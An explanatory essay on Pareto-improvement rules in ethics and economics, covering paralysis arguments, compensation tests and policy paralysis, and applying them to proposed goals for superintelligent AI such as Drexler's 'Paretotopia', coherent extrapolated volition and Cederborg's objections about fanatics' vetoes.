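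They are less sure that staying still counts as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move, staying put looks like killing. They think such cases are unusual, but admit that they are not fully confident that their argument supports immobility. Their preferred solution is to aim deliberately at improving the very long-term future. This would break the symmetry between unforeseen harms and benefits, but it would also impose a very demanding duty to do good. In the calculation above, the trip would become worthwhile once it prevented more than $k$ deaths for each one it caused. An agent under a strict Pareto rule cannot use this solution either, because under that rule no benefit to some people, however large, makes up for a loss to someone else.

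### Judging by expected welfare

The agent can avoid both the argument from numbers and the paralysis argument by comparing people's prospects. When the driver sets out, each stranger is as likely to gain from the unforeseen effects as to lose, so nobody's expected welfare falls, and the driver gets the milk. Similarly, a plan that gives each of 10,000 people a 0.1% chance of a small loss can still improve everyone's prospects.

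MacAskill and Mogensen object with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Suppose this feature gives each resident a 5 in 100,000 chance of being saved and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. Everyone's prospects improve, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use the ambulance. Some will disagree, since we accept ordinary ambulances that sometimes hit people by accident. If MacAskill and Mogensen are right, a rule about prospects protects people less than ordinary morality does.

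This escape also works in fewer cases as the agent learns more. Once the agent knows that Cleo walks everywhere and is never ill, buying the ambulance lowers her expected welfare, so the rule forbids it. If an agent could predict exactly whom its actions would hurt, a rule about expected welfare would forbid the same actions as a rule about results.

### Paying the losers, or only being able to

A more direct way to avoid leaving anyone worse off is to compensate the people who lose. Option D gave Ana and Ben 12 each and left Cleo at 3, one point below S. If Ana can transfer a point to Cleo, the result is 11, 12 and 4, which the improvements-only rule permits. Several decisions taken together can have the same effect if the people who lose from one gain more from another.

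Calabresi agrees that if deals cost nothing, the winners would compensate the losers and every change with a surplus would go ahead by consent. In practice, somebody has to find the losers, work out what each has lost and collect the money. Suppose a new road brings 1,000 people \$100 each and costs 50 others \$500 each, a surplus of \$75,000. If it costs \$80 a head to establish how all 1,050 people fared, the inquiry costs \$84,000, more than the surplus. People also have a reason to exaggerate their losses, and no payment can make up for some losses, such as death.

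In 1939 Kaldor and Hicks proposed tests that do not require the payment. Under what economists now call the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is efficient if the winners *could* compensate the losers so that nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. Kaldor argued that this did not require comparing people's satisfactions, because the government could always carry out such a policy in a way that secured everyone's consent.

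If people can transfer points, D passes this test even if Ana gives Cleo none and Cleo stays at 3. But D was acceptable to Cleo only with the transfer, and she gains nothing from the fact that Ana could have made it. If Ana stood to gain 40 points, the test would allow Cleo to fall to 0. The agent could even make Cleo the loser every time, as long as the others gained enough. The test therefore lacks the protection that made Pareto rules attractive.

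This test also brings back the weighing of one person's gains against another's losses, as Tuzet points out in *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*. He allows that we might check whether compensation is possible using only each person's own ranking of outcomes. But calling the change an improvement when the losers aren't compensated still requires a judgment that the winners' gains matter more than the losers' losses. Calabresi considers two attempts by the legal scholar Richard Posner to avoid that judgment. Posner suggested treating winners and losers as alike because we know nothing about them, but in any real case we soon find out who they are. He also suggested that people would have agreed in advance to live by the test, but nobody ever did, and Calabresi finds it far from clear that they would have.

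A change and its reversal can even both pass the test, a result known as the Scitovsky paradox. Suppose Ana has two loaves and Ben has one cheese in the first situation, and Ana has one loaf and Ben has two cheeses in the second. Each prefers a loaf and a cheese to two of either, and prefers two of something to one. In the move from the first situation to the second, Ana loses a loaf, but Ben could give her his extra cheese, leaving her better off than before and him no worse off. In the move back, Ben loses a cheese, but Ana could give him her extra loaf, with the same effect. An agent could go back and forth, passing the test at every step, without anyone ever being compensated.

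### Counting fewer losses

The remaining way for the rule to permit action is to narrow what counts as a loss. Calabresi imagines a test that counts only financial losses. Many changes would pass it, because people often object out of envy or moral disapproval to things that cost them no money. But anyone who adopts this test has decided that some losses don't matter, and Calabresi argues that economics gives no reason to ignore those losses and count others.

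Tuzet looks to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to interfere with a person only to prevent harm to others, for a reason to exclude some losses. If disapproval of drinking counts as a loss, neither a ban nor its repeal can be a Pareto improvement, so whichever law is in force stays. If only harm counts, disapproval alone cannot block the repeal. The same restriction could keep hostile people from vetoing anything that benefits those they dislike. Tuzet concedes that the line is hard to draw, since a wife who objects to her husband's drinking may be thinking of the household's money and their life together. Counting only harm gives the agent more options, but someone has to settle a moral dispute first, and people whose losses no longer count lose their protection.

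### Reassigning nurses in Copenhagen

The rule permits action when an agent can change who gets what and knows enough about how each person would respond. Johansen (2024), in *Optimal Treatment Allocation under Constraints*, studied a programme in which nurses visited families during a child's first year. He linked records of children born in Copenhagen between 1959 and 1967 to their later education and earnings. Within a district, a newborn probably went to the nurse with the lightest workload, so the assignment was close to random. He could therefore use information such as birth weight and the parents' ages to estimate how each child would have fared with each nurse working in the same district and year.

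Johansen's method rules out every pairing of a nurse and a child that would give the child a worse outcome than at present. From the remaining pairings, it finds the assignment with the best average outcome, while keeping each nurse within her capacity. At least one assignment is always possible, because every child can stay with the same nurse.

An invented example shows what can be lost when the rule permits only inaction. Three nurses can each visit one child, and at present nurse 1 is assigned to Ana, nurse 2 to Ben and nurse 3 to Cleo.

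| | Nurse 1 | Nurse 2 | Nurse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Cleo | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The present average is 4. The best assignment gives nurse 3 to Ana, nurse 1 to Ben and nurse 2 to Cleo, for an average of 7, but Cleo drops to 3. Under the guarantee she must keep nurse 3, so the agent's best option is to swap the other two nurses, which gives an average of 6. The guarantee reduces the possible gain from three points to two, but still leaves the agent something worthwhile to do.

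For Copenhagen, Johansen estimates that the best assignment without the guarantee would have raised average earnings between the ages of 25 and 50 by 4%, or about \$1,815 a year. An assignment chosen for its effect on education would have added about two months of schooling. A simpler method, which gives each child in turn the best nurse who still has room, achieved about half of each gain. His comparison does not include an assignment under the guarantee, so it is unknown how much of these gains would be lost by protecting every child. For earnings, the loss could be anything from nothing to the full \$1,815. Some children could still have earned less under the best assignment, even though the whole distribution of earnings shifted upwards, because others could have taken their places in it.

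The guarantee also depends on the quality of the estimates. Two children with the same recorded characteristics get the same prediction, but one of them may do worse with the new nurse, so in practice the guarantee applies only to expected outcomes. It covers only the outcome that the agent measures, so a guarantee about earnings would not stop a child from ending up with less education.

The reassignment would have used the nurses the city already employed. But the city did not know which nurses suited which children, and it could not have observed the effects on earnings until the children had grown up. Calabresi would class learning this as a discovery, which fits his theory. But an agent with good data can make this sort of discovery, and acting on it need not leave anyone expecting to do worse.

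### Is inaction neutral?

People sometimes overstate how often a Pareto rule requires inaction. Tuzet describes a single donor organ that could go to either of two patients, Adam and Saul, and says the only justified option would be to give it to neither. That follows only if the baseline already gives each of them a claim to the organ. If it would otherwise go to waste, giving it to Adam saves him and leaves Saul no worse off than he would have been. The same reasoning applies to giving it to Saul, so the rule permits either choice.

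When the rule requires inaction, the agent is still making a choice. Calabresi points out that doing nothing affects who gets what, because it gives up whatever the alternatives would have brought. If the baseline is what would happen under inaction, doing nothing can never leave anyone worse off, but only because inaction is being compared with itself. If the baseline is instead how people fared before the act, the rule forbids every option, including inaction, when someone's situation is deteriorating and every remedy would hurt somebody else.

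The rule also favours whatever situation the agent starts from, which critics call status quo bias. The agent may not move from S to D, but if it starts from D, it may not move to S either, because Ana and Ben would lose 8 each. The rule does not rank the two situations and protects whichever came first, even if Ana and Ben got their 12 by theft. An entitlement baseline could correct for the theft. Without one, the agent may not take any points from Ana to help Cleo, even if 3 is too little for Cleo to live on.

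## Proposals that advanced AI should leave every person better off

An act that affects more people is more likely to leave someone worse off, so a Pareto rule seems poorly suited to an AI that could reshape the whole world. Some writers are more hopeful, because such an AI might also produce enough for everyone to gain.

### A thousandfold expansion

The engineer Eric Drexler made this case in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in a 2024 essay of the same title. He starts with two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so that whatever one gains, the other loses. Suppose each has half a unit. If the stock grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other has only 0.15 units, less than a third of what they had before. If the stock grows a thousandfold, the same 90% share leaves the other party with 100 units, two hundred times what they started with. Even a very unequal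 division is then a Pareto improvement on the present.

Drexler also argues that growth on this scale would make people less inclined to grab. For illustration, he assumes that a person's benefit rises with the logarithm of their resources, so each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. The table uses his assumption and adds one, that a failed grab leaves the party where it started. The last column gives the chance of success above which trying for 90% is better than settling for half.

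| Growth of the stock | Gain from half | Gain from 90% | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |

Taking 90% instead of half adds the same 0.59 in both rows, so on this scale growth doesn't make the larger share less valuable. It does change how much a party risks by fighting for it. Drexler thinks real people would care even less about the larger share than the logarithm implies, since most would much rather go from \$100,000 a year to \$200,000 than from \$100 million to \$200 million. But his argument requires people to treat the whole expansion as a single decision. A thousandfold increase is about seventeen successive increases of 50%, and if people faced them one at a time, the first row would describe every step.

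The argument also assumes that people mostly want resources for themselves. Drexler imagines billionaires who remain the richest and build starships while the world's poorest have "only" orbital spacecraft. That would satisfy someone who wants a high standard of living or wants to stay richer than the neighbours, but not someone who wants a larger share of the total than they have now. Drexler also concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He therefore claims only that almost everyone would be better off and almost no one worse off. If "almost no one" meant one person in ten thousand, about 800,000 people would be worse off. Drexler uses this outcome as a goal for diplomacy, and it may be an excellent one, but an AI under the improvements-only rule could not act on it.

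### Delegates who might become dictator

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, assumes less about what people want, because the AI would have to work it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed it as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider every argument, and understood and controlled themselves better. You extrapolate a friend's wishes on a small scale if they ask for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade because you think they would ask for it after looking inside. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it might prevent human extinction but leave people to choose their own pizza toppings.

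People might still disagree about a great deal, so the Arbital entry borrows a "parliamentary model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 for a person unsure which moral theory is right. In Bostrom's version, delegates for the different theories bargain and vote on what the person should do. The CEV version uses delegates who represent billions of people and decide what the AI should do.

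The delegates have to bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each vote counting as a ticket, although the lottery never takes place. Each delegate therefore compares any proposed deal with the random-dictator baseline, which is a random chance of becoming dictator. Under plain majority voting, a united 51% who mildly liked the idea of hurting the other 49% would get their way. The baseline sensibly gives them a reason to compromise, because they have to bargain as if the 49% might win the draw.

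Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals people should give such an AI, found a serious flaw in this baseline and described it in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer. An ordinary person would get $g$ if anyone else became dictator and $-M$ if a fanatic did. To that person, the lottery is worth

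$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g-\varepsilon M.$$

In a note on the same problem, Yudkowsky supposes that fanatics are 1% of the population and that, for ordinary people, the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst −100. The lottery is then worth −0.01 to them. They would rather have nothing, which is worth 0, so the fanatics can demand every resource in exchange for leaving them alone. If the worst outcome were −1,000, the lottery would be worth −9.01, and ordinary people would agree to a certain punishment nine times as bad as the best outcome is good. Cederborg assumes that the fanatics would accept such a deal, because they prefer a near-certain lesser punishment of the heretics to a tiny chance of the greatest one. The more harm a group wants to do, the more it can extract, and a superintelligence could always think of something worse to threaten.

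The size of the problem depends on how bad the worst outcome is compared with how good the best one is. If an AI could make lives only as bad as it could make them good, the lottery would be worth 0.98, and a 1% minority of fanatics could extract very little. Bostrom's original use of the parliament is also much safer, because someone torn between moral theories is unlikely to take seriously a theory whose aim is to thwart the others, whereas among billions of people some will certainly want to hurt others.

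Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He also wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for people of ordinary human intelligence to attempt anyway.

### Allowing only Pareto improvements

The AI researcher known as davidad came to a Pareto constraint while working on a plan to confine powerful AI to limited tasks. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) he writes that any world-changing use of AI should come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens, "both by their own lights" and in terms of their well-being. He proposed to find one with a standard bargaining solution, starting from the random-dictator baseline. When Cederborg objected that fanatics could exploit this baseline too, davidad answered that the random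 dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence.

This gives the proposal two baselines. The world without superintelligence determines the permitted set, and the random-dictator lottery determines what each delegate can expect if bargaining over that set fails. A fanatic who won the draw could no longer have anyone tortured, because the victims would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI. In Yudkowsky's example, the worst an ordinary person can expect from a fanatic rises from −100 to 0. If any other winner would still give that person 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 to them, and the fanatics have almost nothing to offer in exchange for concessions.

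### A veto for Bob

Cederborg replied in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that a Pareto constraint leaves an AI with no permitted option. He argues that in a large population, anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off.

Two people are enough for his argument. Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. He would rather have no powerful AI at all than have an unethical one decide humanity's future, however much it offers him. Bob considers Dave a heretic, and Dave strongly objects to being punished. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than he would be without the AI, and if it doesn't, Bob is worse off by his own standards. Doing nothing also leaves Dave unpunished, so it makes Bob worse off too. An agent can usually fall back on doing nothing because that is the baseline,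 but here the baseline is a world in which the AI doesn't exist, and the AI can't choose that once somebody has built it.

Cederborg builds Bob from common attitudes. Many people think that someone with the power to stop a grave wrong has a duty to do so, as an armed police officer does when a gunman opens fire. Many despise those who get along with wrongdoers, and many care who is in charge for its own sake. Some people say that heretics deserve to burn in hell, and a few of them presumably mean it. Even if nearly all of them would give way for a large enough reward, one who wouldn't is enough to empty the set.

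Bob counts as worse off if the AI leaves Dave alone only because the constraint judges people's lives "by their own lights." He may still have a long, healthy life with everything he could want for himself. The world just goes against his moral preferences, much as in Sen's case of a book that others disapprove of. Economists who call a reform a Pareto improvement rarely count the preferences of people who would like heretics to suffer, and in a debate over tax policy nobody needs to. But a constraint that counts every extrapolated wish gives those people a veto.

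### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

A reader answered Cederborg's argument with an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each. An AI can make up to twenty more cakes and can torture people. Each heretic gains a point for each cake they receive and loses a point for each unit of torture they suffer. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he receives and each unit of torture inflicted on a heretic, and he loses a point for each cake a heretic receives. If the AI gives eleven cakes to the fanatic and one to each heretic, each heretic gains a point and the fanatic gains $11-9=2$, so everyone is better off even though the fanatic hates the heretics.

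Suppose the AI hands out all twenty and tortures nobody. If the fanatic gets $f$ cakes and the heretics get $H$ between them, the fanatic's gain is $f-H$, so he is no worse off as long as

$$f\geq H.$$

Every such split passes, because no heretic loses a cake and somebody always gains. The fanatic could get ten cakes and one heretic the other ten, or the fanatic could get all twenty. If the AI hands out only whole cakes, the improvements-only rule permits 92,378 splits. None of them dominates another, since switching between any two leaves somebody with fewer cakes. The improvements-only rule therefore doesn't single one out, and neither does a rule against dominated options.

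The improvements-only rule does not even exclude torture. If the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one cake and one unit of torture, the heretics end up no better or worse off and the fanatic gains 11, so this too is a Pareto improvement. A rule against dominated options would forbid it, because giving the fanatic all twenty cakes and the heretics neither cake nor torture is better for him and no worse for them.

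The example shows that hostility does not always empty the permitted set. Here only the fanatic is hostile, and the AI can compensate the fanatic with cake. Suppose instead that two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, each lose $k$ points for every cake the other receives. If Gregg gets $a$ cakes and Jeff gets $b$, neither is worse off only if $a\geq kb$ and $b\geq ka$. It follows that $a\geq k^2a$, so if $k$ is greater than 1, neither can have any cake. Having more cakes to distribute would make no difference, because the condition does not depend on the total. Drexler's abundance helps people who want more for themselves, but it cannot satisfy two people who each mind the other's gains more than they enjoy their own.

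Cederborg also uses an example with two people, Gregg and Jeff, who both want to hurt heretics but define heresy differently, so that everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. If neither will give up his hostility in exchange for anything, any improvement in anyone's life makes at least one of them worse off by his own standards.

### Would anyone still refuse?

CEV counts what people would want after learning and reflecting, so Bob might change his mind. The reader who proposed the cakes suggested that much moral disagreement comes from differences in knowledge and experience, which extrapolation would remove. Bob already tolerates unpunished heretics, and he tolerates trade that makes both heretics and fanatics richer. Cederborg answers that Bob objects to an unethical ruler, which the present world doesn't have. New facts may correct Bob's beliefs without changing what he values.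 And for the permitted set to contain anything, extrapolation would have to change everyone like Bob, not just most of them. Nobody knows how extrapolated people would think, so neither side can settle this. Designers could choose a method of extrapolation because it makes Bob harmless, but then the AI would no longer be finding out what he wants.

The reader also looked for an AI that Bob could tolerate. The AI might make its twenty cakes and then dismantle itself, but the reader presumed that Bob cares about the whole course of history, so even a brief rule by an unethical AI would matter to him. The AI might instead hand over to a successor that has no power to punish Dave and so no duty to do so, or create many AIs of merely human ability, none of which would rule the world. Cederborg thinks Bob would reject both plans, because creating a successor that cannot punish Dave is a way of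 leaving him unpunished, and creating thousands of weaker AIs is a way of deciding humanity's future. These answers are consistent with Bob's outlook, but each makes him more unusual, since he now has to prefer a world without the AI even to one in which it only makes cakes.

The reader eventually agreed that no option passes when the baseline is a world without superintelligence, and proposed using a world where the AI has been built but does nothing. Bob could not then complain that the AI exists, because it exists in the baseline too. Doing nothing would always pass, so the set could no longer be empty. Cederborg responded with a second Bob, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge. To him, the AI takes over only when it first acts without punishing Dave, so he vetoes everything except inaction. The reader found him less convincing than the first Bob, but under a strict rule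 he has the same veto as anyone else.

Disregarding hostile preferences would silence both Bobs only if it also covered their objection to an unethical AI, which they can present as a view about the AI alone. Even that would not be enough. Cederborg imagines two admirers of ancient Egypt, Intef and Ahmose, and a ruined temple whose stones were reused to build a newer one, which also fell down. Intef believes that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Neither wishes anybody harm, and either demand would be easy to meet on its own, but there is only one set of stones. If each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilds the wrong temple, the permitted set is empty again. Cederborg admits that very few people would give up everything an AI could offer for such a reason, but his argument needs only two people in a population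 of billions.

Arbital's original account of CEV would not let Intef or Ahmose block everything. If two people want different juices and you can bring only one kind, it suggests finding a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, then flipping a coin if necessary. It also calls the idea that nothing could help a large group of people implausible, since you could at least feed the hungry. davidad's original wording, "as close as possible", also permits outcomes that fall short of a Pareto improvement. Cederborg's argument defeats the strict constraint but not these looser aims. If the AI only has to come close to a Pareto improvement, however, somebody has to decide whose losses it may overlook.

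The most obvious candidates for exclusion are people whom no compensation would satisfy. Cederborg warns against leaving them out. The most influential people would then be fanatics whose demands the AI could only just meet, and those demands might concern how other people live. The cake example shows part of the problem. If the fanatic minded each heretic's cake three times as much as he does, the heretics could have at most five of the twenty cakes between them. If he minded nineteen times as much, they could have one. The Pareto constraint stops him from profiting by threats, but the more he resents the heretics, the less they can receive.

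People whom the rule doesn't count could do much worse. Suppose the AI counts only two people, a fanatic who regards half the population as heretics and an altruist who cares about the average quality of life. Everyone's quality of life is now 4. If the heretics fall to 1 and everyone else rises to 9, the average rises to 5, so the altruist approves. The fanatic approves too, so the change is a Pareto improvement for the two people who count. Cederborg fears that a small enough group could agree on an outcome that many people outside it would consider worse than extinction.

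His own suggestion, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, is to give each person a say over the preferences that concern them. The AI would ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. Fanatics in a parliament could no longer use the threat of torture, because their victims would never approve. He leaves the definitions open, and borderline cases matter a great deal. Bob can insist that his preference is about the AI's character, not Dave. Intef's demand concerns stones, so he would keep his veto under a strict Pareto constraint.

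The suggestion works in the cake example. The fanatic's resentment of what the heretics receive is a preference about them, and the heretics wouldn't approve of counting it. Without it, he gains from his own cakes and loses nothing from theirs, so he can no longer block a fair division. But he also loses the power to block unfair ones, and the permitted set grows from 92,378 splits to all 10,015,005 ways of dividing twenty whole cakes among ten people.

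## When the rule permits many outcomes and selects none

When an AI had twenty cakes to share between a fanatic and nine heretics, the improvements-only rule permitted 92,378 splits, none of which dominated another, and the AI still had to choose one. The second form of the impotence objection generalises from cases like this. A rule has to narrow the options to guide a choice, and the Pareto comparison narrows them very little because it ranks one option above another only when nobody loses, which is rare. *The Unsolvable Dilemma of a Paretian Policymaker* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2004) describes the problem as a conflict between consistency and completeness: a method of assessing policies that never violates the Pareto principle may be unable to answer important questions about social welfare.

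### How many options survive

Suppose that ten people each rank 100 options independently and at random, with no ties. Each person prefers a given option $y$ to another option $x$ with chance 1/2, so all ten prefer $y$ with chance

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

Any of the other 99 options might dominate $x$ in this way, so the chance that at least one does is at most 99/1024, or about 9.7%. On average, then, at least 90 of the 100 options are undominated. The exact average is higher because several options often dominate the same one. It also depends heavily on the number of people.

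| People ranking at random | Average number undominated, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

The improvements-only rule has the opposite problem. If S is one of the 100 options, there is a 94% chance that no other option improves on it, in which case the rule permits only S.

Random rankings exaggerate how much people disagree, since nearly everyone wants to avoid hunger and disease. The number of undominated options depends on how many different rankings there are, regardless of how many people hold each one. If a million people split into two camps, each with a single shared ranking, only about five options are undominated.

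A Pareto rule excludes fewer options when people only partly agree. Suppose people share a standard but each departs from it in a tenth of comparisons, independently of the others. The chance that all ten people in a group prefer the better of two options is then 35%, compared with 0.1% under random rankings. With 100 people, it falls to about 1 in 38,000. If nine people rank 100 options identically and a tenth person ranks them in reverse, the rule excludes none of them. So the premise that Pareto comparisons narrow little is right for large or bitterly divided groups, but often wrong for a few people with similar aims.

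### Policy paralysis

The calculation assumes that the agent knows what everyone prefers. In *Interpersonal comparisons of utility and the policy paralysis problem*, the economist Michael Mandler (2000) showed that doubt about this can remove what little guidance is left. He considers two tests of whether a policy is optimal. A policy passes the unanimity test if it is Pareto-optimal, and the welfare-function test if it maximises some social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one number. The two tests agree when policymakers know people's characteristics. But if policymakers have only a probability for each of several possible models, and the models meet a weak diversity condition, every policy passes the welfare-function test. This holds whatever the probabilities are, so slight doubt about a model that used to provide clear guidance is enough to cause paralysis.

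An invented example shows the idea behind the result. A town whose residents all have the same tastes must choose a park budget $t$ between 0 and 10. There is a 98% chance that the residents do best with a budget of 6, a 1% chance that they dislike parks and do best with 0, and a 1% chance that they love parks and do best with 10. In each case their welfare falls with the square of the distance from their best budget. If the town were certain of the first model, only 6 would be optimal. But a social welfare function can multiply welfare under each model by a factor of its own:

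$$W(t)=-\left[0.98\,k_1(t-6)^2+0.01\,k_2\,t^2+0.01\,k_3(t-10)^2\right].$$

This function is highest at a weighted average of 6, 0 and 10, and we can choose factors that put that average anywhere from 0 to 10. For example, setting $k_1=1$, $k_2=196$ and $k_3=0$ makes a budget of 2 optimal. If the residents were only half as likely to dislike parks, doubling $k_2$ would give the same answer, so the probabilities don't limit which budgets can be optimal. The models are diverse enough for this because, at any budget between the extremes, the residents want more under one model and less under another.

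A factor of 196 looks absurd, but the town can reject it only by deciding how a point of welfare for someone who dislikes parks compares with a point for someone who likes them. These are two people the same resident might turn out to be, and a strict Paretian refuses to compare different people. The unanimity test avoids paralysis by giving each resident a single *ex ante* preference, a ranking of policies before anyone learns which model is true. That amounts to fixing the factors. With equal factors, the best budget is 5.98. Mandler finds that, under weak conditions, this test supports changing almost every existing policy, but only because it relies on a demanding kind of comparison between people.

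The paralysis isn't always complete. In *Policy effectiveness* (2004), Mandler concedes that adding possible models until every policy becomes optimal is problematic, and that in some robust cases, some policies are not optimal. If nobody in the town could love parks, no choice of factors would justify a budget above 6, though the town would still have no way to choose among budgets from 0 to 6. He also finds that policymakers usually have no reason to respond to small changes in circumstances. For example, a budget of 2 would remain optimal if the residents' most likely ideal rose from 6 to 6.1.

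In later work Mandler gets a similar result from incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options neither ranked nor judged equally good. Suppose each of 1,000 residents would pay at most \$10 for another acre of park, but would want at least \$30 to give one up. Together they would pay \$10,000 for an acre and demand \$30,000 for losing one. If an acre can be bought or sold for \$20,000, the town can justify neither buying nor selling. In *The Trouble with Welfare Economics*, Mandler (2025) argues that gaps like this make a wide range of park sizes optimal. Cost-benefit analysts get a definite answer by using only the smallest valuations, here \$10, which biases their advice against parks and other public goods.

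*Welfare and Policymaking* (2025) proposes an "availability test" that does not rely on preferences. A policy change passes if everyone can still afford whatever they originally bought. They may not be better off, but according to the paper, nobody can legitimately object. The test avoids the problem of unknown and incomplete preferences, but several changes may pass, and the policymaker then needs some other reason to choose one.

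### Ranking more pairs

Another way to get more guidance is to weaken the demand for unanimity. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, tests a very cautious version. For a group of $n$ people, one situation is better than another if $n-1$ of them are better off in it and the last person is not worse off. The last person also counts as not worse off if the two situations cannot be compared for them, for example because that person exists in only one of them. Even this small change produces a cycle.

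| Situation | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | does not exist |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | does not exist | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | does not exist | 4 | 2 |

In each situation but the last, two people do better than in the next, and the third exists in only one of the two. The principle therefore ranks 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and so on down to 6. But it also ranks 6 above 1, because in 6 Ben has 4 instead of 3 and Cleo has 2 instead of 1. So whichever situation an agent chooses, another is better. Sakamoto proves that the same thing happens in any group of two or more people. It can also happen when everyone exists in every situation but has incomplete preferences. In his example, three gifted people cannot say whether it is better to be a scholar, an artisan or an artist, although each prefers more success within any one career.

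We could break the cycle by assigning a welfare level to non-existence, but this brings in the comparisons that Pareto rules were meant to avoid. If the level is low, assigning one also has the unwelcome consequence that a huge population just above it can count as better than a smaller one whose members are all very well off. If we instead leave such pairs unranked, one person for whom the two situations are incomparable can block a change that everyone else wants. Sakamoto's result shows that even a slight extension of the Pareto principle can fail to select anything, though it does not affect the ordinary principle when the population is fixed and everyone's preferences are complete.

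### Can a Paretian prescribe?

In *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian* (2007), the legal scholar Robert Hockett goes further and argues that Paretianism cannot recommend anything at all. He distinguishes preferences, which are about things such as goods and services, from principles, which are about whose preferences should count and for how much. His target is strict welfarism, the view that a situation's goodness depends only on how well it satisfies people's preferences. A strict welfarist must therefore judge two situations equally good if each person's preferences are satisfied equally well in both.

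Hockett then asks us to accept as an axiom that anyone who uses a social welfare function to say what ought to happen must think the world better, other things being equal, if somebody is using that function to guide judgments. Otherwise, he suggests, they would have no reason to use it. But two worlds could satisfy everyone's preferences equally well and differ only in whether somebody is using the function. The axiom implies that the world where somebody uses it is better, while strict welfarism implies that the two are equally good.

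The axiom is hard to accept. A doctor can recommend a treatment without thinking that recommending has any value apart from its effects on patients. Likewise, a strict welfarist can value policy analysis only because it helps satisfy people's preferences, so once those effects are held equal, nothing remains to value. Hockett's claim that a prescription needs a principle behind it is more plausible. An agent that follows a Pareto rule has to accept a principle about preferences, that no one should lose for the sake of others' gains, even if nobody in the population prefers it.

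### Excluding and selecting

The main reply to the objection is that a constraint only has to exclude some options, and the agent can use something else, such as a selection rule, to pick from those left. A speed limit guides drivers without determining where they go. Nozick treats rights similarly, as limits within which people make their own choices.

How much the constraint contributes depends on what the agent would have chosen without it. The no-worse-off rule stops an agent that maximises the total from choosing D, which would make Cleo worse off. That is important guidance, even though the rule still permits S, A, B and C. The rule against dominated options adds nothing for this agent, because a dominated option never has the largest total. That rule matters only when the agent cares about something besides how well off people are, such as equality or respect for promises.

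It helps such an agent to apply the constraint before the selection rule. Sakamoto cites a 2001 theorem by Kaplow and Shavell about social welfare functions that give some weight to things other than people's welfare and whose rankings change continuously as welfare changes. Any such function must sometimes fail to rank an option that makes everyone better off above the alternative. If it ranks keeping a promise above breaking it when everyone is equally well off either way, it will still do so when breaking the promise would make each person very slightly better off. An agent that removes dominated options before it considers promises avoids this failure, but its choices change abruptly, since even a tiny gain for everyone rules out keeping the promise.

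Three familiar selection rules disagree about A, B and C. The first chooses the largest total, the second makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, and the third maximises the product of everyone's gains over S, a rule that comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining:

$$\prod_i\left[u_i(x)-u_i(S)\right].$$

| Selection rule | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
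| Total | 17 | 15 | 17 | A or C |
| Worst-off position | 4 | 5 | 4 | B |
| Nash product | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

The product for A is $5\times0\times0=0$ because Ben and Cleo gain nothing, and the product for C is also zero. Only B gives everyone something, so only B has a positive product. A and C tie on the total, so an agent that used the total would still need a coin flip or another rule to choose between them.

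The rules also require different information. If Cleo's figures are multiplied by ten, the ranking by total changes, but B still has the highest Nash product, so the Nash product doesn't require a common scale for different people's welfare. Maximising the worst-off position does require one, because if Cleo's figures were ten times smaller, she would be the worst off in every option and the rule would select C, the best option for her. But the Nash product depends on the baseline. If Cleo is entitled to 5, only B and C are permitted, and both have a product of 0 because she gains nothing from B and the others gain nothing from C.

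Nash's bargainers could also agree on lotteries. The lottery with the largest product of expected gains gives B a 5/9 chance and A and C a 2/9 chance each. Ana and Cleo then expect to gain 5/3 of a point each, and Ben only 5/9. Ben gains less because no option gives him more than 5. The problem of choosing a division arises again in game theory with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as in the original, however they would have played it.

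An agent could also use rough comparisons between people, which Pivato proposes as a compromise between exact comparisons and none. Suppose Ana's and Ben's points are worth the same, while one of Cleo's is worth between half and twice as much. A then has a larger total than B throughout that range, although A and C remain unranked. The agent could reject B without knowing Cleo's exact scale, but only if it had already decided to rank by totals.

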